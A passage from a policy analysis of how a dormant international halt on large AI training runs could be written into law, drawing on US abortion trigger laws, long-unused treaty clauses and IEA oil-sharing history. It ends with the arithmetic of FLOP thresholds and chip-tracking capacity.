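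Within hours of the ruling, the administration imposed replacement tariffs under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Section 122 allows tariffs of up to 15 per cent for 150 days. This power is much smaller than the one Trump had claimed under IEEPA, but the statute plainly covers tariffs. Likewise, a law authorising a halt, even with a short time limit, would be far more useful than an argument that IEEPA allows one.

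Britain has a broader emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make regulations against an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. These powers would probably be enough for the first weeks of a halt, provided ministers could show that the danger was urgent and that existing laws might not deal with it in time.

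### Drafting a law that most of these courts would accept

The legislature should write the prohibition itself, including who must stop, what counts as training and what the penalties are. The treaty body would then decide when the ban starts. If that body can also lower the FLOP limit, the statute should repeat the treaty's floor for that limit. That gives American judges a boundary to enforce and German judges a programme that parliament has approved.

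A national official should turn the finding into a domestic order by publishing it within a fixed time, perhaps 48 hours. The statute should let the official check only that the right body made the finding, under the right article and by the required vote. The American statute would also need to provide for a finding by the president as a backup. Because the Supreme Court ruled one-house vetoes unconstitutional in 1983, Congress would have to control the halt through regular renewal votes.

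The order should apply to every run above the limit, and any list of companies should serve only to help officials deliver it. Each company should receive written reasons with the order so it can prepare a challenge. The court should be able to release a company that falls outside the ban, or cancel the order if the treaty body made the underlying finding improperly. If evidence contains a rival's secrets, judges could appoint a lawyer with security clearance to examine it on the company's behalf, as British courts already do in some national security cases.

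Ireland might still need a referendum, and no wording would force the Chinese leadership to publish a finding it disliked. The United States could repeal its law by an ordinary act of Congress. Negotiators can reduce these risks by having each government publish its halt law before the treaty enters into force, along with its lawyers' opinion on how a court would treat it. This would reveal any gaps while there was still time to amend the law.

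## US state abortion trigger laws as dormant legislation

No legislature has passed a standby halt law, so nobody knows how one would fare in court. The best American evidence comes from state abortion trigger laws, and it is useful whether or not those laws were right. By June 2022 thirteen states had passed bans that would take effect only if the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, its 1973 ruling that the Constitution protects a right to abortion. The Court did so on 24 June 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*.

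Nash and Guarnieri's *13 States Have Abortion Trigger Bans*, published shortly before the *Dobbs* ruling, grouped the laws by when they would take effect. Three would apply at once, three after 30 days, and seven once an official certified that the condition was met. Four of the laws dated from 2005 to 2007. States passed the other nine after Justice Anthony Kennedy retired in 2018, which led some states to expect *Roe* to fall, according to The New Republic.

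| State and year of law | What had to happen | Took effect in 2022 | Days after ruling | Early court orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, 2019 | Ruling alone | 24 June | 0 | Judge blocks it on 30 June; appeals court restores it on 1 August |
| Louisiana, 2006 | Ruling alone | 24 June | 0 | Judges block it twice before August |
| South Dakota, 2005 | Ruling alone | 24 June | 0 | None |
| Arkansas, 2019 | Attorney general certifies | 24 June | 0 | None |
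| Missouri, 2019 | Attorney general, governor or legislature gives notice | 24 June | 0 | None |
| Oklahoma, 2021 | Attorney general certifies | 24 June | 0 | None |
| Utah, 2020 | Legislature's chief lawyer certifies | 24 June | 0 | Judge blocks it on 27 June |
| Mississippi, 2007 | Attorney general certifies, then 10 days | 7 July | 13 | Judge refuses to block it |
| Wyoming, 2022 | Governor certifies, then 5 days | 27 July | 33 | Judge blocks it the same day |
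| North Dakota, 2007 | Attorney general certifies, then 30 days | Never | – | Judge blocks it on 27 July and 25 August |
| Idaho, 2020 | Formal judgment, then 30 days | 25 August | 62 | Federal judge limits it in emergency care |
| Tennessee, 2019 | Formal judgment, then 30 days | 25 August | 62 | None |
| Texas, 2021 | Formal judgment, then 30 days | 25 August | 62 | None |

Seven of the thirteen trigger bans took effect on the day of the Dobbs ruling. Two months later, ten were in force and judges were delaying the other three. That was fast, but all thirteen legislatures wanted their bans to succeed, and a government under pressure from AI companies might not want its treaty obligations to take effect.

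### How one word added a month

The Texas act was to take effect on the 30th day after any of three events: the issuance of a Supreme Court judgment overruling *Roe* "wholly or partly", any other decision by the Court recognising the states' power to ban abortion, or a constitutional amendment restoring that power. *The Problem with Dobbs and the Rule of Legality* (Aceves, 2022) reproduces the clause.

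The Supreme Court publishes its opinion on the day it decides a case, but its clerk issues the formal judgment later, which leaves time for a request to rehear the case. In *Dobbs* the judgment came on 26 July, 32 days after the opinion. The Texas Attorney General's *Updated Advisory on Texas Law upon Reversal of Roe v. Wade* (2022) announced the next day that the state's trigger law would take effect on 25 August, 30 days after the judgment. Idaho's and Tennessee's laws were also timed from the judgment and took effect on the same date. Louisiana's ban depended on "any decision" that reversed *Roe*, so it began with the opinion.

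Waiting for the judgment gave Texas a date that nobody could sensibly dispute. On the day of the opinion, TDCAA, the state's association of prosecutors, predicted litigation over when the new crime began, because the trigger was so unusual (*Interim Update*, 2022). By late July, no lawsuit to block the trigger law was known, according to The Texas Tribune's *New Texas law increasing penalties for abortion providers goes into effect* (2022).

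The words "wholly or partly" were riskier, and Texas was lucky not to need them. Chief Justice John Roberts wanted to uphold the Mississippi law at issue in *Dobbs*, which banned most abortions after 15 weeks, without overturning *Roe*. If four other justices had joined him, Texas could have argued that the Court had partly overruled *Roe*, and clinics could have replied that the ruling allowed a time limit but not a complete ban. Evaluations of AI models usually produce partial results, so a halt law with similar wording would probably run into this problem the first time it was used.

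### Officials who had to certify

Trigger laws that required an official's certification took effect as quickly as automatic ones when the official was ready. Missouri's attorney general signed his opinion within minutes of the ruling. A proclamation by the governor or a resolution of the legislature would also have put the ban into effect, so no single vacancy or refusal could have kept it dormant. Officials in Arkansas, Oklahoma and Utah acted the same day. All of them had been able to prepare since early May, when Politico published a leaked draft of the Supreme Court's opinion. The 19th (2022) gives the leak as the reason people expected the decision.

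Wyoming was slower because its attorney general had up to 30 days to advise the governor, who certified on the 28th day. Mississippi's attorney general had to determine that the Supreme Court had overruled *Roe* and that the courts would probably uphold the state's ban. She did so in three days, but a less willing official could have spent months on the second question.

North Dakota's trigger law required the attorney general, Drew Wrigley, to certify that the Supreme Court had issued its judgment. He misread this condition and certified on 28 June, four weeks before the Court issued it. The state's only abortion clinic sued, and on 27 July, the day before the ban was due to begin, Judge Bruce Romanick blocked it because the certification was premature. Wrigley certified again, which moved the date to 26 August. The delay gave the clinic an extra month, in which it persuaded the judge that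 the ban probably violated the state constitution, and he blocked it on that ground.

### Untested exceptions and older laws

Every ban had an exception for a threat to the pregnant woman's life, and some also had exceptions for serious injury, rape or incest. While *Roe* stood, most women whose pregnancies became dangerous could end them under the general right to abortion, and Gilles (2023) notes that the narrower right based on life or health mattered in only two fairly infrequent settings. Doctors therefore faced prison terms under bans whose medical exceptions courts had seldom interpreted.

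In Texas the exception covers a "life-threatening physical condition" that puts the woman at risk of death or serious damage to a major bodily function. Doctors and patients argued that they could not tell how ill a woman had to be to qualify. The state's Supreme Court rejected their challenge in May 2024, and the legislature clarified the wording in June 2025, almost three years after the ban began. In Idaho the federal government obtained a court order limiting the ban the day before it took effect, because federal law required hospitals to provide emergency care that the state's exception might not allow.

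A training halt would need exceptions too, perhaps for safety research or small medical models. These exceptions would be untested, and each would tempt developers to reclassify their work. Regulators could reduce the problem by publishing worked examples and asking developers to dispute them while the law was still dormant.

Texas had never repealed its abortion statutes from before 1973, and the attorney general told prosecutors they could enforce them during the 2021 trigger act's 30-day waiting period. Clinics won a temporary order against the old statutes, but the Texas Supreme Court allowed civil enforcement while the case continued. The waiting period therefore gave clinics much less time than the act's wording suggested.

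Oklahoma had seven overlapping bans on Nash and Guarnieri's list, with different penalties and methods of enforcement. Nash, a policy analyst, told KQED that trigger laws would supersede a state's other bans, but Louisiana clinics complained that several trigger provisions conflicted and that it was unclear which applied. A halt law should list the statutes it overrides. Otherwise a developer could claim to be obeying an older licensing rule, or a regulator could use a weaker power because it carried less legal risk.

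### The cases that lasted until 2026

Overturning *Roe* removed the federal obstacle to the trigger bans, but the bans still had to comply with state constitutions, several of which contain rights that the US Constitution lacks.

In 2012 Wyoming's voters passed an amendment giving people the right to make their own health care decisions, in response to President Obama's health insurance law. A judge blocked the trigger law partly because of this right, and the legislature passed two replacement bans in 2023. The state's Supreme Court struck down both by four votes to one on 6 January 2026. The justices recognised that the amendment's drafters did not have abortion in mind, but refused to add words to exclude it (The Independent, *Abortion stays legal in Wyoming as its top court strikes down laws*). The governor planned to ask for a rehearing (Merzbach 2026, *Abortion remains legal in Wyoming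 after state's Supreme Court throws out bans*). By November the state was appealing against a ruling on later restrictions, including mandatory ultrasounds (Wolfson 2026, *Wyoming AG asks high court to rebuff ruling on 3 abortion laws*).

North Dakota's Supreme Court refused in March 2023 to lift the order blocking the trigger law. The legislature passed a revised ban the next month, and Judge Romanick struck it down in September 2024. The state Supreme Court restored it in November 2025. Three of the five justices thought it unconstitutional, but the state constitution requires four votes to strike down a law. The ban should have taken effect 30 days after a certificate, but it took more than three years and a second act of the legislature.

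Utah's ban was in force for three days before a judge blocked it. In August 2024 the state's Supreme Court kept that order in place while the lawsuit continued, so an older law allowing abortion up to 18 weeks still applied. Missouri voters added a right to abortion to the state constitution in November 2024, and a judge ruled the following month that the state's ban was unenforceable. In 2025 legislators put a repeal of the amendment on the ballot for November 2026.

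The provision that defeated Wyoming's abortion bans came from a dispute about health insurance, which is a warning for anyone who drafts a halt law. A halted developer could look for similar protection in a constitution such as Germany's, which protects freedom of research.

### Whether dormant laws escape the voters

Legislators can pass a dormant law more easily than one that applies at once. Fagan's *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules* describes a proposal by the legal scholars Daniel Herz-Roiphe and David Singh Grewal to overcome deadlock by delaying a reform's effect, because lawmakers may then accept a difficult change that they would refuse if it took effect immediately. Backers of a dormant AI halt rely on the same reasoning.

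Aceves objects that public support for a trigger law may fade between its adoption and its activation, yet the law takes effect without a new vote. South Dakota's ban took effect 17 years after it passed and Mississippi's after 15, and by then many of the legislators who passed them had left office. He also argues that a trigger law hands the legislature's power to the US Supreme Court, and concludes that the bans were void from the start. A Kentucky judge accepted a version of the delegation argument in July 2022, but the Kentucky Supreme Court rejected it the following February. Its reasoning fits older federal rulings on laws that take effect only when a specified event occurs.

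Wallace-Wolf (2026), in *Law, the Rule of Law, and Trigger Laws*, answers both points. When the Supreme Court overruled *Roe*, it was deciding a case, as courts ordinarily do, and it wrote none of the bans. Fading support affects nearly all legislation, including laws that phase in over years or apply only in wartime, and a later legislature can repeal any of them, as Illinois did in 2017 with a trigger law from 1975. Wallace-Wolf concedes that legislators may not notice that a law has lost support, or may lack the will to act.

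Later votes suggest that a law's age is a poor guide to its public support. South Dakota's ban was the oldest of the thirteen, but in November 2024 the state's voters rejected an amendment that would have protected abortion. Missouri's ban was only five years old when voters there adopted an amendment protecting abortion on the same day. Idaho's voters defeated a ballot proposal on abortion in 2026. These results are only rough evidence, because ballot measures differ in wording and voters who reject one do not necessarily support the existing ban.

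Certification adds some accountability because an elected official has to sign a document. The Center for American Progress, which opposes the bans, argues in *Some States Are Ready To Punish Abortion in a Post-Roe World* that officials who activate dormant laws share responsibility for the consequences. Voters can therefore blame the official who signs, which also gives that official a reason to hesitate.

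Wallace-Wolf's own objection, which is harder to meet, is that legislators pass a trigger law before they can know the reasons for the decision that will activate it. If the Supreme Court had overturned *Roe* while asking states to protect people who had relied on it, the trigger laws would have taken effect without any response to that request. His argument concerns laws that wait for a court, and he is more lenient toward those that wait for a war or an emergency. But a legislature would also choose a training halt before it knew what kind of danger the treaty body would find. If the finding concerned copies of a model already in use, stopping new training might be the wrong remedy or an incomplete one. The treaty body could publish its reasons with the finding, and the legislature could meet within weeks to adjust the response while the halt stayed in force.

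### When the outside event is a technical finding

It was clear on 24 June 2022 that the Supreme Court had overturned *Roe*. The Court published its decision and the vote, and no other body could contradict it. Disputes over the trigger laws were about dates, certificates and the content of the bans. An AI Safety Institute's finding might instead express a probability, rest on confidential tests, or conflict with another institute's result. The institute could also discover a fault in its test and withdraw the finding a month later, so a halt law would need a rule for ending the halt after a withdrawal.

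A numerical trigger avoids some of this. In 2013 Illinois passed a law to end its part in an expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poorer Americans, if the federal government paid less than 90 per cent of the cost, according to an article republished by the Social Trends Institute. *Dynamic Legislation*, a law review article favouring self-updating statutes, cites proposed tax cuts that would shrink if economic growth fell short. These triggers work best when a trustworthy office already publishes the number. No such office does this for training runs, and the developer would usually be the main source for its own FLOP count.

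Evaluators would also know what their finding would trigger. Wallace-Wolf accepts that a state could distort a court's reasoning by attaching an unrelated penalty to its ruling, such as withdrawing all welfare payments. He argues that the abortion bans did not do this, because the power to ban abortion was the question before the Court. A training halt would be as closely related to a finding of danger, but the cost of a halt could still make evaluators reluctant to report one. Supreme Court justices have lifetime appointments, while the staff of an AI Safety Institute may depend on the government for their budget and on developers for access to models. The law could require evaluators to report test results against a standard fixed in advance, and leave the legal consequence to a separate official.

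A two-month wait like the one in Texas would be far too long for a training halt. A halt could begin within days if the waiting period started when the treaty body published a numbered finding. Allowing more than one certifier, as Missouri did, would protect against a missing or unwilling official, provided the law also had an automatic start like the one in Australia's test-ban act. But judges blocked the Louisiana and Kentucky laws within a week, even though both had taken effect without an official's signature. This is a strong reason to keep a halt order in force while a court hears the developer's challenge.

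## Treaty clauses first used after long disuse

NATO allies first invoked the alliance's mutual-defence clause the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it had been in force for 52 years. South Dakota's abortion ban took effect 17 years after the legislature passed it. A dormant halt obligation in an AI treaty might go unused for as long as either.

Governments have invoked at least four long-unused clauses within two weeks of a crisis. Two are treaty clauses, which states can change only by amending the treaty. The other two are in EU secondary law, the directives and regulations that EU institutions adopt under the treaties and can amend or repeal without a new treaty.

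| Clause | Kind of law | Unused for | Time from event to invocation | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's Article 5 | Treaty, 1949 | 52 years | 1 day conditionally, 21 days in full | All 19 allies, by consensus |
| EU mutual defence clause, Article 42(7) | Treaty, in force from 2009 | 6 years | 4 days | France |
| EU Temporary Protection Directive | Secondary law, 2001 | 20 years | 8 days | National ministers, on the European Commission's proposal |
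| Escape clause in the EU's budget rules | Secondary law, 2011 | 8 years | 12 days after the WHO declared a pandemic | The Commission and national finance ministers |

### NATO in 2001

According to NATO (2001), the allies agreed on 12 September 2001 that Article 5 would apply if the attack on the United States proved to have come from abroad. Business Insider's *NATO is still living with the consequences of a historic decision* recounts that some members were not yet sure of the attack's origin. The allies confirmed the invocation on 2 October, so they took about three weeks to settle the one fact on which their duty depended, even though the attack was highly visible.

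Two days later they agreed to eight measures that the United States had requested. Some relied on NATO's existing forces, including its standing naval forces and early-warning radar aircraft (statement republished by International Information Programs, 2001). Seven of these aircraft helped patrol American skies from mid-October until mid-May 2002.

Article 5 requires each ally to take only "such action as it deems necessary". The United States wanted this freedom in 1949 because it was wary of an automatic military commitment. In 2001 an ally could meet its duty by sharing intelligence or opening its airfields. The United States ran the first air strikes on Afghanistan, which began on 7 October, largely outside NATO's command.

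### France in 2015

Gunmen and suicide bombers attacked Paris on 13 November 2015. Three days later, President François Hollande told the French parliament that he would use Article 42(7). The clause obliges EU members to help a member that suffers "armed aggression on its territory" (Hillion and Blockmans, 2015, *Europe's self-defence*). France formally invoked it on 17 November, and Federica Mogherini, the EU's foreign policy chief, announced that day that Europe had "responded yes" (Rehrl, *Invoking the EU's Mutual Assistance Clause*).

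Nobody had used the EU's mutual assistance clause before France invoked it in 2015, so its scope and the role of the EU institutions were unclear, according to the European Parliament's *The EU’s mutual assistance clause*. France arranged help with each government separately. Agence Europe's *France uses exceptional clause of Treaties to mobilise other member states* (2015) described the invocation as more of a "political act" than a use of the clause for its stated purpose.

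Germany and the United Kingdom were among the countries that decided on initial contributions within days, according to Anghel and Cirlig's *Activation of Article 42(7) TEU* (2015), but some contributions needed parliamentary approval. The House of Commons approved air strikes in Syria on 2 December and the German parliament approved a military mission on 4 December, about three weeks after the Paris attacks. With a standby law, an AI halt would not have to wait for such votes.

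### Two EU laws

The EU wrote the Temporary Protection Directive after the Balkan wars of the 1990s. It lets large numbers of displaced people live and work in the EU without waiting for individual asylum decisions. Ministers must first find that there is a "mass influx", which the directive does not define with a number.

According to the Lowy Institute, EU governments did not use the Temporary Protection Directive when Syrian refugees arrived in 2015 and 2016, despite a call from the European Parliament. The EU Migration Law Blog reports that governments thought the rights it granted were too generous, and many believed that ordinary asylum systems could cope. In 2020 the Commission concluded that the directive "needs to be repealed" and proposed a replacement.

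Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, before the EU had adopted that proposal. By 27 February ministers had indicated broad support for using the old directive, although Poland did not yet think it necessary, according to Agence Europe. The Commission proposed activation on 2 March. EU Law Analysis (2022) reports that ministers agreed the next day and formally adopted the decision on 4 March, with immediate effect. Approval needed only 15 states with 65 per cent of the EU's population, according to the migration policy organisation ICMPD, but the vote was unanimous. Member states should have written the directive into national law two decades earlier, so officials did not have to wait for new legislation. The directive has since protected millions of people, according to Destination Europe's *Temporary Protection Directive* (2024).

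A contributor to the ASILE research project who had studied what should count as a mass influx concluded after the activation that the missing definition had not been the real obstacle. Governments had different reasons to act in 2022. Ukrainians could already enter the EU without a visa, so refusing them protection would have overloaded the asylum offices without keeping them out.

The EU's budget rules normally limit government deficits to 3 per cent of GDP. A 2011 reform added an escape clause for a severe downturn across the EU or the euro area, provided that governments' debts remain sustainable. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced on 17 March 2020 that she would use it (European Commission, 2020). Finance ministers agreed by consensus on 23 March that the conditions were met (Council of the EU, *Video conference of economics and finance ministers, 23 March 2020*,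 2020).

The 12 days in the table depend on the starting point, since the WHO had declared an international health emergency over the new coronavirus on 30 January, 53 days before the ministers' decision. Evidence of dangerous AI might also build up gradually, with no obvious day to start counting from. The escape clause released governments from a duty, so its quick use is weak evidence of whether they would accept a new one.

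### The inspection that nobody requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows any member to demand a challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. Under Article IX, members should first try to resolve doubts by consulting each other, but they keep the right to demand an inspection. MIRI's draft also provides for challenge inspections.

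Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have often accused each other of violations without requesting a challenge inspection. The United States accused Iran, and Cuba accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay. After a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018, the United States, France and the United Kingdom bombed Syrian sites within a week. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that under international law they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. In 2021 the Arms Control Association was still urging members to "establish a precedent for challenge inspections".

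The reasons for this are probably political, since the OPCW does not lack inspectors. It has staff who train for such inspections, and it got a team into Syria within weeks in 2013. An inspection that found nothing would appear to clear the accused state. The accuser might have to reveal intelligence sources to tell inspectors where to look, and could expect a demand to inspect its own sites. Members also had a less confrontational option. An OPCW fact-finding team, working with Syria's agreement, reached Douma two weeks after the attack.

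Some officials and analysts have warned that challenge inspections will lose their political credibility and stop deterring cheats if nobody uses them. The first request also becomes more provocative with each year that passes without one, because the accused state can ask why it alone deserves such treatment.

### The oil-sharing trigger

During the oil crisis of 1973 and 1974, industrial countries could not organise a joint response because it needed the unanimous consent of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's members. The founders of the International Energy Agency (IEA) tried to avoid the same problem in their 1974 agreement, which requires the agency's staff, the Secretariat, to make a formal finding when the members' combined oil supplies have fallen, or probably will fall, by 7 per cent. Members must then cut consumption by 7 per cent and share the available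 oil by formula. A separate trigger covers a country that loses more than 7 per cent of its own supply.

The IEA Secretariat's finding takes effect within 24 days unless about three-quarters of the member countries, holding at least 60 per cent of the votes, block it. Like the Iran snapback, the procedure puts the burden on those who want to prevent action. The IEA's own legal history calls this delegation to civil servants a significant innovation.

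The first test came in May 1979, after the Iranian revolution, when Sweden, whose shortage had passed 7 per cent, asked for the single-country trigger. The agency's Governing Board, made up of member governments, found "insufficient support" and sent the matter back to the Secretariat. The Secretariat attributed the shortage to special conditions, including a severe winter, lower Soviet deliveries and price controls. Several oil companies said they were willing to consider helping, and the shortage eased.

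The Secretariat had evidently made no formal finding, so Sweden had to win support on the Board. If there had been a finding, Sweden's opponents would have had to assemble a majority to block it. A treaty can protect a technical body's finding from politics, but only if the body makes one. In June 1980 the agency's director widened the grounds for not making a finding, writing that the system was not intended for ordinary market fluctuations, strikes or shortages that would soon end.

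IEA members' combined shortage never reached 7 per cent in the 1979 oil crisis, so the main trigger was not met. In March 1979 they agreed instead to cut demand by 2 million barrels a day, about 5 per cent of their consumption. The target was not legally binding and did not set a share for each country. According to the IEA's history, both features weakened it, and oil prices doubled that year. In 1984 members adopted a more flexible system for releasing emergency stocks and cutting demand, which requires a political decision each time it is used.

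Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and the embargo that followed took 4.3 million barrels a day off the market, but the members' shortage again stayed below 7 per cent. On 11 January 1991 they approved a plan that was still looser than the sharing system but gave each country specific measures, so everybody knew in advance what each government would do. They activated it six days later, on the first day of the air war, to supply another 2.5 million barrels a day within 15 days.

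In February 1995 the Board went further, agreeing that even if a shortage reached the threshold, members would normally consider stock releases and other measures before sharing oil. The treaty text did not change, but governments had largely given up the automatic response it was written to guarantee.

In 2026 a war that began on 28 February cut oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz to less than a tenth of their earlier level. All 32 members of the International Energy Agency (IEA) agreed to release 400 million barrels from their reserves, the agency's sixth and largest joint release, according to The Whistler's *IEA To Release 400 Million Barrels Of Oil Amid Middle East Crisis* (2026). Biller reports in *IEA* that they agreed on 11 March, 11 days after the war began. Japan and South Korea, both members, buy most of their crude oil from the Gulf, so either could plausibly have met the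 single-country threshold for oil sharing. The IEA's history confirms only that nobody had activated oil sharing by 1995, but all six joint actions since the agency's founding were stock releases.

GAO's 1981 report *Unresolved Issues Remain Concerning U.S. Participation In The International Energy Agency* found errors in the system's data, misleading figures for emergency stocks and no comprehensive way to settle price disputes. *IEA's Weakening System*, an editorial in Oil & Gas Journal, argued that a 7 per cent shortage might never be recorded. A buyer that loses one supplier outbids others for a replacement, so the damage appears as a higher price. A FLOP trigger could miss the danger it is meant to detect in much the same way.

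The International Energy Agency's preparations were more useful than its trigger. Members had to hold oil stocks equal to 90 days of imports, which made the later releases possible, and they had laws and reporting systems ready. But in August 1990, American oil companies still needed official approval before they could give the agency confidential data without risking antitrust liability. The approval took eight days, and the law that allowed it was due to expire at the end of September, in the middle of the crisis. Congress renewed it. Rival AI developers required to share their training plans could face the same legal risk.

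### Testing the explanations

Under the doctrine of desuetude, a rule can lose its legal force because nobody applies it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not list disuse as a ground for ending a treaty, though the parties can agree to abandon one. Governments still relied on all four clauses in the table after long disuse. In 2001 the allies described their commitment as "no less valid" than when they made it. The EU directive remained law because the EU had not yet acted on the Commission's proposal to repeal it. The legal risk to a dormant halt obligation is therefore small, but the oil case shows a political risk, because governments can keep a clause in the text while agreeing among themselves to try everything else first.

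Trained staff seem to affect whether governments invoke a clause less than they affect what happens afterward. NATO had aircraft ready and used them. The EU's defence clause had no dedicated force behind it, yet France invoked it within four days. The IEA and the OPCW maintained staff and procedures for mechanisms that nobody activated.

Fear of setting a precedent explains the disuse of challenge inspections best, because a state that requests one makes it easier for others to demand the same. It explains less about oil sharing, because a country that refused to help in one crisis might need help in the next.

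Unanimity rules explain very little about why clauses go unused. The 19 NATO allies reached consensus in a day, while the Temporary Protection Directive, which needed only a qualified majority, stayed unused throughout 2015 and 2016. The two mechanisms that nobody used were also the easiest to start on paper, since both would go ahead unless a large majority objected. This may have discouraged governments, which have more reason to keep a mechanism from starting if they cannot easily stop it.

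The burden a clause would place on governments and the choice it left them best explain which clauses were used. NATO allies and EU members chose their own contributions in 2001 and 2015, and the budget clause gave governments more freedom. Oil sharing would have stopped members from deciding how much oil to keep, and a challenge inspection would have opened military sites to foreigners. The Temporary Protection Directive is a partial exception because it grants refugees a fixed set of rights. But the refugees were already arriving, so activating it was less of a burden on governments than leaving it unused.

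Six cases can't give a reliable success rate. Clauses that were never needed are hard to count, and a defence clause that deters every attack leaves no invocation to study. People notice avoided clauses only when somebody argues that governments should have used them. Counting each clause once also hides the occasions when governments could have used it but didn't. The table lists the Temporary Protection Directive as a success, but governments passed over it in at least one earlier crisis. The sample also leans heavily towards Europe, where most of the governments involved were already close allies.

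### What a dormant halt shares with the clauses that worked

Like the earlier clauses, a dormant halt would probably keep its legal force through decades without use, and ministers could invoke it within days if they agreed on the danger. A sudden, visible event would help, as it did in 2001, 2015 and 2022. A laboratory finding might not, especially if experts disagreed about it.

The burden of a halt looks much more like that of oil sharing. A halt would depend on a technical finding and impose a fixed sacrifice on politically influential companies. Drafters could make it easier to invoke by copying Article 5 and letting each state take the action it thought necessary, but a single state that did very little could defeat the purpose. They would do better to require every state to stop training above the threshold and let each government decide matters such as compensation and penalties.

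The Swedish case also suggests that a halt treaty should require its technical body to publish, at regular intervals, a finding on whether the trigger has been met, with its reasons. Evaluators could then not avoid a difficult decision by saying nothing. A government that disagreed would have to challenge a published finding, and its opponents would know which evidence it rejected.

Drafters also have to decide whether to offer a milder alternative to the halt, such as extra inspections or a short pause for one developer. Governments would probably choose it first, as IEA members did. That could help if the danger was uncertain, and the 1991 oil plan worked well because every country's part was settled in advance. But oil stocks can make up for a shortage after it begins, and nothing comparable can do that for a late halt. A milder response should therefore have a fixed end date, after which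 the full halt begins unless the technical body withdraws its finding.

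## The enforcement capacity that must exist before activation

IEA members could release 400 million barrels of oil in March 2026 because they had filled their tanks years earlier. A training halt needs preparation too. Before the trigger is reached, officials must know where the large computers are, have inspectors who can enter the buildings, and be able to check that other countries have stopped. A government without this capacity could order a halt, but its rivals would have little reason to believe that training had stopped.

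*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists the measures that a halt might need and rates how ready the technology is. The three researchers saw no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or monitoring them continuously. They judged that moving chips into declared sites would take significant effort and that location checks built into the chips had no working prototypes. All three work at MIRI and call their ratings preliminary. But if the ratings are roughly right, governments could start on the most basic measures now, and most of the delay would come from passing laws and hiring people.

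| Capacity | Rough time to build from nothing | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Register of AI chips and data centres | 4 months for a first version, 2 years for the smallest clusters | Deadlines proposed by Scher and colleagues |
| Agency with staff and legal powers | 18 to 32 months | American law and rules for the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Reporting by cloud providers | About a year after a law passes | Deadline in the American chip-tracking bill |
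| Inspectors with access rights | Up to 4 years | The chemical weapons inspectorate, 1993 to 1997 |
| Tested procedure for stopping and sealing a run | Several months | A guess, since no state has tried it |
| Way to confirm that other states have stopped | Days for the largest sites, 2 to 5 years for secure controls on the chips | Estimates cited by Scher and colleagues |

Governments could build most of these capacities at the same time, so the total time would depend on the slowest one. Starting from nothing, they would need roughly two to five years.

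### The arithmetic behind the limits

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. It would also require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared, monitored site, because inspectors cannot watch every computer.

The two rules are consistent. Assuming, as the draft does, low-precision arithmetic and chips that are busy half the time, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and sixteen perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶.

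- 10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
- 10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63.2 million seconds, or two years

The owner of an unmonitored cluster could therefore reach the monitoring threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the ban threshold. Larger clusters would take much less time. An appendix to the draft sets out how soon authorities should find clusters of each size after the agreement enters into force.

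| Cluster size (H100 equivalents) | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for finding clusters above this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

For the three smaller sizes, the deadline falls around the time that a cluster of exactly that size could finish a banned run. Clusters just below the next size up could finish several before the deadline. Authorities might not find a cluster of 9,000 chips until day 10, by which time its owner could have completed seven banned runs of 31 hours each. Likewise, the owner of 900 chips could finish seven before day 100.

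Scher and colleagues would reduce this problem by starting before the agreement enters into force. Authorities would already be monitoring the location of clusters above 1,000 chips. Governments would also train staff and prepare sites to receive relocated chips, and companies that expected the agreement could install security equipment themselves. A dormant halt gives governments time to make these preparations, but the time helps only if they use it.

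The arithmetic also limits how far states can lower the ban's threshold later. If they lowered it to 10²³ FLOP, the owner of a 16-chip cluster could reach it in only 73 days. To restore the two-year margin, states would have to cut the largest unmonitored cluster to one or two chips, and inspectors would have far more owners to monitor.

### Finding the chips

The largest sites are easy to find. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellite images can show the substations, transmission lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

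For smaller clusters, governments would rely on mandatory reporting, which they could check against the sales records of chip makers and server companies. They could also interview technicians and offer to buy chips or house them in monitored sites. None of these methods works well against a government that wants to hide its own chips. MIRI's appendix estimates that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, and sales records would show those chips in the wrong country.

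New chips are easier to track because so few factories make them. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories produced all the main processors for AI chips, though he called this speculative. But monitoring factories doesn't cover chips that companies have already sold, and that stock grows quickly. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years, and expect international tracking to become harder the longer it is delayed.

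### Chip-tracking law in late 2026

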